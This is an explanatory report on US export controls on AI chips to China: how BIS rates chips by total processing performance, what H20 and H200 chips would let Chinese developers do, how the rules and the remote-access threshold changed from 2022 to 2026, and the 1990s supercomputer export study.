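# What US-made AI chips would enable Chinese developers to do, and how policymakers assess it

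## The chips, the rules and the question

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export its most capable AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. American companies design most of the leading ones, and Nvidia is far ahead of the rest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, decides which chips need a license and how readily to grant one. It has both tightened and loosened the restrictions since they began. Officials justify them on national security grounds, arguing that with enough of these chips China could build AI that strengthens its armed forces and intelligence services.

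The rules set exact thresholds, but what the chips would add is less clear. Suppose a Chinese company buys 10,000 H200s, an Nvidia chip that BIS conditionally opened to Chinese buyers in January 2026. Without them, the company would still have Chinese chips, perhaps some weaker American ones, and perhaps rented time on machines abroad, and its engineers would work around the shortage as best they could. The counterfactual gain is what the H200s would let the company do beyond that.

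### Four things the chips could buy

Developers use AI chips for training, the calculation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model. Inference can answer users, generate data for training other models, or run the model as an agent. An agent works through a task over many steps with little supervision. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) it uses.

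If the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H200s would finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in about 29 days. The same number of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, would need about 195 days.

The company could use that difference to train a better model. If it ran the H200s for the full 195 days, the training run would be 6.7 times as large. Estimating how much more capable the model would be is a separate problem, and probably the hardest part of the subject.

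Or it could finish training the same model five and a half months sooner. That might matter a great deal in a close race, but hardly at all if the weapon or product that needs the model takes years to build anyway.

It could also use the chips to serve more users or run more agents instead of training models. A finished model needs chips every time someone uses it, and an agent that works for hours needs far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question. Even with an excellent model, a company with too few chips has to ration access, raise prices or offer a smaller model. For some concerns, such as thousands of agents probing foreign computer networks at once, the number of copies running may matter as much as the model's quality.

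Developers also use chips for experiments. Before a developer commits to a large training run, its researchers test ideas in many smaller ones, and a good part of the progress in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given level of performance takes) comes from that work. Extra chips for experiments improve models indirectly, by helping the company find methods that reduce the computing power every later run needs.

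These uses compete for the same chips, and a real company would divide its supply among them. Officials seldom distinguish between the uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule, comes closest. It covers computing power for "training or running" advanced models, which includes both training and inference, but it doesn't specify whether the concern is better models, earlier models or more research.

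### How the rules measure a chip

BIS rates chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The current formula goes back to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest TPP.

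This measures only peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out the speed of the links between chips, which matters when thousands of them work on one training run, and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the processor to a very fast worker on an assembly line, who gets little done if the parts arrive slowly. The gap between calculating speed and memory has widened. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, traced Nvidia's chips from the mid-2000s through 2025 and found that 16-bit calculating speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

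Slow memory slows a chip down most in inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the whole model once. The arithmetic for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, takes it less than half a millisecond. (Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces both times.) With a single user, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data, and faster arithmetic would hardly help. Serving many users together does help, because reading the model once can produce a token for each of them.

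Nvidia's H100 and newer H200 have the same peak calculating speed on Nvidia's data sheets, and therefore the same TPP. But the H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes against 80) and faster memory (4.8 terabytes a second against 3.35), which TPP does not measure. When Nvidia compared the two chips on a pair of large language models, the H200 ran one model 1.6 times as fast as the H100 did and the other 1.9 times as fast. Some of the speedup came from serving more requests together. In the test with the larger speedup, Nvidia gave the H200 32 requests at a time and the H100 only 8.

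### Is an H200 worth 13 H20s, or 1.2?

The figure of 13 comes from *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), a note by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights that compared 3,958 trillion operations a second for the H200 with 296 trillion for the H20. Nvidia's H200 specifications list the 3,958 trillion figure for 8-bit calculation, but with a footnote mark beside it. *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a specification page from SemiAnalysis, another chip research firm, lists the chip's "dense" 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion, exactly half the figure TechInsights used.

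Recent Nvidia chips have hardware for "sparse" calculation, which works when at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. A chip can double its rated speed by skipping the zeros. Dense calculation doesn't require any zeros, and BIS counts only the dense figure.

The H20's 296 trillion is harder to check, because Nvidia does not seem to have published a data sheet for the chip. When a prospective buyer asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum (*Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*), the reply was to try the sales team. The figures in circulation come from the trade press. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, 148 trillion at 16 bits, 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, but does not specify whether the operation rates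 are dense or sparse.

The export rules suggest, though, that 296 is a dense figure. If it is, the H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, one of the 2023 thresholds, as one would expect of a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. If the figure were sparse, the TPP would be 1,184, and Nvidia would have given up far more speed than it had to.

So TechInsights appears to have divided a sparse number by a dense one. With dense figures for both chips, the H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, which is 6.7 times the H20's. Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly estimated that allowing sales of H200-class chips would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, a reduction by a factor of 6.7. The H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's.

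| Measure | H20 | H200 | Ratio | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed as TechInsights compared it (trillion operations a second) | 296 | 3,958 | 13.4 | No real use; it appears to mix dense and sparse |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 | A better model, the same model sooner, many experiments |
| Memory size (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 | How many users or agents fit on a chip |
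| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 | How fast each user or agent gets output |

As a first estimate, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 for training, provided the links between the chips keep up. For serving users, it is between 1.2 and 6.7 times as fast, depending on how many people share a chip. With the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users on an H20 and around 206 on an H200. The H200 is only about 1.2 times as fast with fewer than 37 users on each chip, but its advantage would approach 6.7 times with several hundred.

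That calculation is idealized, and the ratio is lower for long tasks. The chip stores working notes on every conversation and must also read them from memory for each new token. An agent that has worked for hours has a lot of notes. For this reason, SemiAnalysis says the H200's extra memory matters most for long tasks.

H20s suit some experiments better than others. Small training runs depend on arithmetic, as large ones do. But developers also improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of attempted answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing those attempts is inference, so a company short of training capacity might get more out of H20s than their TPP suggests.

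### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, BIS began to require licenses for chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips, setting the limit for the links at 600 gigabytes a second. The rule blocked sales to Chinese buyers of the A100 and H100, Nvidia's leading chips at the time. Nvidia then made versions of the two chips with slower links, the A800 and H800, which it could still sell in China.

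**In October 2023**, BIS dropped the link speed test and relied on TPP and a new measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. From November 17, exporters needed a license, which BIS would presumptively refuse, for any data center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. This requirement now covered the A800 and H800. Exporters of chips in a band just below these thresholds had to notify BIS. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a large one. *All In*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, notes that 5.92 is just under the A100's density of 6.04.

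Nvidia's next response was the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. To stay out of even the notification band, a chip with that TPP needed a performance density below 3.2, and therefore more than 740 square millimeters of silicon, a large area for relatively little computing power. The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could make the H20's memory as fast as it liked.

**2024.** BIS banned sales to China of the stacked high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, from the generation known as HBM2E upward.

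In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May it said it would not enforce the rule. In April the government halted H20 sales by requiring a license, and Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licenses. The government then said it would take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December President Trump approved exports of the H200.

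**January 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the approval into a regulation on January 15 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and the MI325X, which is made by Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, are below both limits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which came out in 2024 and each join two pieces of silicon, are above them. Exporters have to certify, among many other things, that the chips are not for military use, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau.

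**In May 2026**, BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' sites abroad. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a summary of the guidance by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that shipping advanced chips to a company headquartered in China has required a license since November 2023, wherever the site is.

**November 2026.** The next rule covered remote access, the rental of chips in a data center elsewhere. It took effect on November 19 and requires exporters to get a license if they know that a data center, in any country, will supply Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account, adds that data centers already above that level have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS exempted systems that recommend products on shopping sites and posts on social media. It also put license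 requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion (controlled chips moving on to buyers who may not have them). It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule as well. The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of the earlier rules' "artificial intelligence", as an executive order requires. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

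### The Chinese side

The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia is Ascend, the line of AI chips from the telecommunications company Huawei. What Chinese developers could do without US chips depends at least as much on Ascend's supply as on its quality, and US controls on manufacturing equipment and memory limit both. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it uses a slower method that is more prone to error. Defects ruin a larger share of chips when the chips are large. In Rhodium Group's illustration, 20 random defects on a silicon wafer would ruin about 3 percent of small phone chips but 30 percent of chips the size of an A100. CSIS also reported, in its review of the 2022 to 2024 controls, that Huawei's best AI processors still depended on HBM2E memory from Samsung, a supply that the 2024 rule cut off.

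Among the developers who would use the chips, DeepSeek is probably the best known abroad. A Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, it released a model in January 2025 that shook US stock markets. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spinoff also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models.

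These companies would use 10,000 H200s in different ways. ByteDance and Tencent have hundreds of millions of users, so they could easily use all of the chips for inference. A smaller laboratory might use most of them for experiments and one large training run.

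## What the US government says the chips would be used for

Chinese developers would probably use a good share of those H200s for chatbots and shopping recommendations, but the United States restricts the chips for other reasons. BIS explains each rule in a background section, and these sections are the most direct public statement of what the government thinks China would do with more computing power. Because officials write them to justify decisions they have already made, they are better evidence of what officials fear than of what the chips would make possible.

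### Weapons and surveillance in 2022

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China was already using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It said China was also using it in autonomous systems for radar, jamming, signals intelligence (intercepting communications and other signals) and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software adapts to an enemy's signals as it encounters them. According to BIS, weapons designers were using it for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the authorities were using AI tools to monitor and track citizens without regard for human rights.

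These uses require very different kinds of computing. Simulating a nuclear explosion is a physics problem that needs a supercomputer but no AI model. A jamming system may run a small model on one processor aboard an aircraft. Surveillance involves running AI models on video from enormous numbers of cameras. The same chips can be used in a supercomputer or an AI data center, and BIS covered all of these uses with one set of limits.

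BIS's evidence was mostly about 28 Chinese organizations on its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply. The US government believed that four of them were involved with supercomputers used in nuclear explosive work. It had listed five more for military ties and for work on exascale machines, which do a billion billion calculations a second, and another seven for supporting China's military or its weapons programs. BIS also quoted the US intelligence agencies' public 2021 Annual Threat Assessment, which forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

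This is reasonable evidence that Chinese weapons programs want fast computers, but much weaker evidence of how much American chips would help them. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, with computers far weaker than a modern phone, so the question is how much better its next warhead would be with American chips, or how much sooner it would be ready. BIS argued in general terms that faster chips help with the heavy computation needed to model nuclear explosions and missiles. In the rule's background section, it did not estimate how many chips any of the feared uses would take. It mentioned "extensive United States government consideration" of what the chips enable but did not describe that work.

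### From weapons to models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its October 2023 rules as revisions of its October 2022 controls. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the half that covers chipmaking tools, opens by revisiting the 2022 controls. BIS changed how it measured chips, but its stated concerns stayed nearly the same. In announcing the new rules, it again cited military decision-making, electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and on human rights it singled out facial recognition.

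The larger shift came in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two rules. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covered the checks that chip factories must run on their customers. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, kept the 2023 chip thresholds and applied them worldwide, according to a law firm's summary, Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

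The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Weights are, roughly, a model's parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. BIS applied the controls to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those whose developers publish the weights. Controlling weights makes sense if the worry is a very capable AI model, because a stolen copy saves the thief the whole cost of training, but it would make little sense if the worry were a supercomputer for simulating warheads. When it announced the rule, the White House said powerful AI systems could help develop weapons of mass destruction, aid mass surveillance and support offensive cyber operations, which had not been on the 2022 list.

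When BIS loosened an export control in January 2026, it did not list any new dangers. The rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, mentions weapons and military uses only as things an exporter must rule out. BIS's stated aim is to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This standard is relative, so a sale could be acceptable even if it helped a Chinese weapons program, as long as the United States stayed ahead. BIS also called the change necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but did not explain how selling H200s to China would secure them.

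The November 2026 rule on remote access went back to naming dangers. In it the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run advanced models, and that such models could support military and intelligence work. It gives examples:

- more effective weapons of mass destruction
- advanced conventional weapons
- coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption
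- algorithmic theft
- weaponized disinformation

"Algorithmic theft" is the least clear of these examples. It might mean breaking into American companies to steal their methods, or perhaps distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The examples do not include surveillance of citizens, which was prominent in 2022.

In this rule, "advanced SI models" means advanced AI models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the order behind the change in terminology to September 29, 2026, and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that it applies to federal documents and communications. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but BIS was not claiming that Chinese companies are close to building one.

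Between 2022 and 2026, the US government's argument gained a step. In 2022, it said China was putting the chips to military use. In 2026, it said the chips would train or run a model, which could then help with something dangerous. Its wording also changed, from "are being used" to "can be used" and "could threaten". The newer argument fits how AI has developed, since one general model can now write software, plan an attack on a network and answer questions about chemistry. But it depends on more conditions. The extra chips have to produce a better model, or many more copies of one. The model has to give real help with the weapon or cyberattack, beyond what a weaker model would give. And the people who build weapons or break into networks have to get access to it. The government asserts in its official texts that these conditions can be met, but does not quantify any of them.

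### Who does the assessing

Licensing officers at BIS receive the applications, and a 1995 executive order lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review any of them. Energy is included partly because it runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, whose scientists are experts in what warhead simulations require. When the departments disagree, the case goes through a series of committees and can, in principle, reach the president.

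BIS publishes its rules, its guidance and an annual report, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps license applications confidential. Outsiders seldom learn what a company asked to sell, what the Defense Department thought of the sale or why the government approved it. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that its January 2026 policy would bring in about 100 more applications a year. Any one of them could cover thousands of chips, so much of the government's assessment may be in those confidential files.

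The intelligence agencies publish their yearly threat assessment and classify most of the rest of their work. An unclassified summary can help show that China wants a military capability, as the warhead forecast in the 2022 rule did. It is much less likely to explain how an analyst linked a quantity of chips to a weapon, since that would reveal what the agencies know about Chinese programs and how they know it. Outsiders can't tell whether the classified work includes such an analysis.

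The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is more open, and publishes results from its tests of AI models, including Chinese ones. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, like BIS, belongs to the Commerce Department. Its tests measure what a finished model can do, so they can show that a Chinese model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, but not how good it would have been with twice the chips.

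It is hard to tell who did the technical work for the November 2026 rule. BIS lists the head of its own AI, computers and telecommunications division as the contact for technical questions, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, and Treasury does not normally review export licenses. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This doesn't make the rule wrong, but it leaves unclear whose judgment its numbers reflect.

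In their rules, US officials imply some doubt about what the chips would enable. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" would be better. It also required licenses for Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China, even when they cannot determine what the chips are for. BIS explained that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it harder to tell which items have a forbidden use. BIS was admitting uncertainty about end use, meaning what a buyer does with the goods, and officials could still be confident about what the chips can do.

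The policy changes are harder to reconcile with confidence. An H200 does the same calculations today as it did in 2025, when BIS would presumptively have denied a license to export one to China. In its January 2026 rule, BIS did not report any new finding that the chip is less dangerous than officials had thought. It may have weighed the commercial benefits differently, judged that China could get similar computing power elsewhere, or carried out a decision by the president. None of these would require a new estimate of what an H200 enables.

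### What the seller of an H200 must show

In January 2026, BIS set several specific limits that exporters can apply. The best known are the limits on the chip itself, a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. With the bandwidth limit, BIS was now restricting a feature that matters for inference as well as training.

BIS does not explain in the Federal Register how it arrived at either number. It most likely based them on existing products. It describes the policy as covering "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", and the H200 is comfortably inside both limits. AMD's MI325X only just fits. AMD rates it at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,920, 80 below the limit. A threshold based on the needs of weapons designers or of AI training would be unlikely to fall so close to an existing chip's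 performance.

The policy also applies only to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. That stops Nvidia from designing another chip for China to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H20.

The rule in the Federal Register also limits quantity. Its preamble caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States. The regulatory text applies the cap to aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together. For a single chip model, the two versions are equivalent because every unit has the same TPP.

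Suppose American customers had bought 100,000 H200s. The cap would then allow up to 50,000 to go to China. Working together at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, those 50,000 chips would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. The cap rises in proportion to American purchases. This serves the stated aim of keeping China behind the United States, but it has no particular connection to the point at which a Chinese model might become dangerous.

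Other conditions, which take up a good part of the certification, protect American buyers and don't concern what China would use the chips for. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any order from a US customer, and that chip factories won't divert production from American users.

The exporter must promise that the chips will not go to military or military intelligence users, or to anyone working on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. None of these users may have remote access to the chips either. The buyer must explain how it screens its own customers and how it guards the building that houses the chips. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the customers in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries who will rent the chips remotely.

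If the buyer is a cloud company, the conditions also cover models trained on the chips. The company may not share the weights of those models with users not disclosed in the license unless BIS authorizes it, and it may not give military users access to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". This is the closest the January rule comes to the reasoning of the AI Diffusion Rule, since it treats a model as something that can still pose a danger after the chips have finished training it. The restriction on sharing weights is awkward for a company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and publishes the weights of many Qwen models for anyone to download. On a plain reading, Alibaba would need BIS's permission to publish the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s, because publishing them would share them with undisclosed users.

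The laboratory that tests each shipment confirms that TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory size are no higher than the application states. There is no comparable test for promises about how the chips will be used, which rest on what the exporter learns from the buyer. But BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

Under the January policy, BIS reviews a Chinese company's application for H200s case by case if the chips are for a data center in Shanghai, but presumes denial if they are for a data center the company owns in Malaysia. This difference is hard to explain by capability, because the chips would be equally useful in either place. American officials would probably also find the Malaysian data center easier to visit.

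### Renting, and the line at 12,000,000

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid much of this by renting computing capacity. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. The regulations dealt with things that cross a border, and a company in Beijing did not import anything when it ran calculations on a machine in Singapore.

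The new rule requires a license above 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, and BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls". Companies based in Macau and in other countries under a US arms embargo face the same limit as Chinese ones. A data center owner who starts with other customers and later supplies Chinese companies above the limit needs a license at that point. BIS will review applications case by case, so they may still be approved.

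Morrison Foerster adds that BIS counts data centers together when they share work over a network as if they were one site. The firm also says BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal. The rule took effect as an interim rule and is open to public comment until January 19, 2027, so the threshold could still change. The firm regards the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key points for the industry to raise.

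The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that the rule prevents the use of chips "at a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models. This describes the 12,000,000 figure more than it explains how the bureau arrived at it, but the description can be compared with what that much computing power would do.

Each H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824, which is just under the threshold, and 758 exceed it. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, each chip performs about 396 trillion operations a second, and 758 chips together perform about 3 × 10^17 a second.

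DeepSeek-V3, which the Hangzhou laboratory released in December 2024, makes a convenient yardstick. A standard estimate of the size of a training run is six operations per parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing by 3 × 10^17 gives 11 million seconds, or about 127 days. The table repeats this calculation for two larger runs and shows how many H200s would finish each in 100 days.

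| Training run | Time on 758 H200s | H200s needed to finish in 100 days | Aggregate TPP of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 127 days | 965 | 15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 386 days | 2,924 | 46 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 29,242 | 463 million |

DeepSeek's own figures provide a check on the first row. The company reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which have the same peak speed as H200s for this purpose. On 758 chips, that would take 153 days instead of the row's 127, because DeepSeek got about 33 percent of peak 16-bit speed and the row assumes 40 percent. The 2,048 chips would have had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, so a data center renting them out today would need a license.

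The 12,000,000 limit restricts training fairly strictly. A company that stays below it can repeat DeepSeek's 2024 training run in four or five months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold BIS set for model weights in January 2025, would take too long to be useful. How much that matters depends on how much capability a larger run adds and how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. As methods improve, the same number of chips will train a better model each year, so the limit will become looser unless BIS lowers it.

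Running the full DeepSeek-V3 requires holding its 671 billion parameters in memory, which takes 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Five H200s can hold them, and a standard server with eight has memory left for the temporary data the model stores for each conversation. A company renting 757 H200s could fill 94 such servers. If each server handled 50 agents at once, which is a guess and depends a good deal on how long their tasks are, the company could run 4,700 agents around the clock without anyone needing a license. That many agents would be a serious tool for cyber-espionage, which BIS lists among its concerns, if the model were good enough.

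BIS adds sites together only when they are linked. A company might rent 757 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centers and have 7,570 chips with no license required, unless another provision of the rule covers the arrangement. The chips would be of little use for one large training run, because they would need to exchange results constantly, but the separation would hardly matter for running agents or many small experiments. The threshold is therefore much better suited to stopping a large training run than to limiting inference, although the rule names both.

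The control covers chips that meet BIS's technical thresholds for advanced processors, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them. Based on the published specifications, a foreign data center of any size that used only H20s would seem to fall outside the rule. H20s are weak mainly at training, so this gap also helps with inference more than training.

### Can a number stand for a use?

Critics of thresholds can argue that the dangers on the official lists require very different amounts and kinds of computing. A model that identifies ships in satellite pictures may take a few chips and a few days to train. Disinformation requires a decent language model and an audience. Nuclear simulation mostly needs 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates the H200 at 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Because BIS uses a chip's highest TPP, an AI chip's score usually reflects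 its speed at low-precision arithmetic. A manufacturer could remove most of the 64-bit hardware, making the chip far worse for warhead design, without changing its TPP.

The same number also catches a great deal of harmless work. A Chinese hospital group that trained a model to read X-rays on 1,000 rented H200s would be over the line, and a military contractor with 700 would be under it. (The contractor might still run into the separate rules on military users, if the data center knew who it was.)

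One argument for numerical limits is that regulators can check them. A laboratory can measure a chip's total processing performance (TPP) in an afternoon, a data center operator can count its chips, and an exporter can work out whether it needs a license before signing a contract. Judging how chips are used would require knowing what they were running day after day. The US government said in 2022 that China's mixing of civilian and military research makes this hard to know, even for people close to the transaction. A limit on quantity also restricts uses that nobody has thought of yet, which is useful because the technology changes quickly and the government's own list of concerns has changed so much in four years.

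This is a good argument for having a threshold, but it gives little help in choosing one. If the dangerous abilities appear only in models trained on very large amounts of computing power, a threshold well below that amount gives a safety margin while restricting some ordinary business. If smaller models have those abilities too, or if the danger lies in running many copies, a threshold based on training will miss the danger. An official choosing between 12 million and 120 million would need to know which of these is true.

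The November threshold applies to computing power supplied to Chinese companies, so a data center has to know who owns its customers as well as how much computing power it supplies. A firm registered in Singapore may have a parent in Shenzhen, so the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and exporters to look into indirect ownership.

The rule also takes use into account by exempting commercial recommender systems, on the ground that they "do not pose the same national security threat". That is probably right for military uses, and the exemption spares companies like ByteDance, whose business depends on such systems. But it fits a little awkwardly with the fear of weaponized disinformation, since a social media site's recommender affects how many people see a false story. The exemption also means a data center has to show what it uses its chips for, because the same chips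 can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and their total processing performance (TPP) is the same for both.

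## How supercomputer exports were assessed in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government tried to work out, one use at a time, how much computing power a rival would need. Export controls covered supercomputers, but the limits kept falling behind the industry. By the early 1990s, the rules were treating workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) as supercomputers. In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned two academics and a consulting engineer to study where the line should go. Their study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), was done in about three months, but it gave performance figures for a long list of military uses, which BIS has not done in its rules on AI chips.

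The rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. Like TPP, the rating is based on the hardware's calculating rate, adjusted for the length of the numbers. It doesn't account for software. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored about 408 Mtops, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In 1995 the limit was 1,500 Mtops.

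### What buyers could get, and what weapons needed

Goodman and colleagues started from three conditions that must hold for a limit on computer exports to make sense. There must be important military problems that require a powerful computer, hostile countries able to use the answers, and a practical way to keep the computers from those countries. If these conditions hold, the limit should be set above the most powerful computer a foreign buyer can get anyway and below the least powerful one that could solve the military problems.

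The study set the lower edge at the most powerful machine that governments and manufacturers could not keep track of. It considered each machine's size, its price, how many units were in use, whether dealers sold it, and whether owners could upgrade it themselves. Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, sold a two-processor computer for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million, but a customer could buy the small one and add processors later without telling anybody. The study treated such machines as uncontrollable about two years after they went on sale, which put the lower edge at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. It projected that the edge would reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997.

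For the upper edge, they asked the people who ran military programs how little computing power would be enough. This was an unusual question for engineers, who normally want a bigger computer, and the study acknowledges that some answers were subjective. There was time for interviews on only a small fraction of the roughly 700 Defense Department uses under review. For the rest, the study relied mostly on a database of the computers people had and wanted.

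| Use | Computer in use (Mtops) | Least that would do (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation nuclear weapon | None; mechanical calculators | None |
| F-117A stealth aircraft design | 189 | 0.8 |
| F-22 fighter design | 958 | Probably 189 |
| A candidate design for a later strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Infrared detection of missiles approaching a ship | 8,980, in development | 7,400 |
| Modeling sound in shallow water | Typically 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 |
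| Military weather forecasts at 45-kilometer detail | 10,625 | Just over 10,000 |
| Modeling turbulent flow to quiet a submarine | 21,125 | 21,125 |

The F-117A shows why the study considered how much computing power a project needed as well as which computer it used. Lockheed's engineers designed the plane on an IBM mainframe, but senior scientists there estimated that a machine with less than 1/200 of its performance rating would have just met their requirements. An export limit based only on the mainframe's rating would have been far too high to block the computers needed to copy the plane. The study points to advanced composite materials as a bigger obstacle to copying it than computing.

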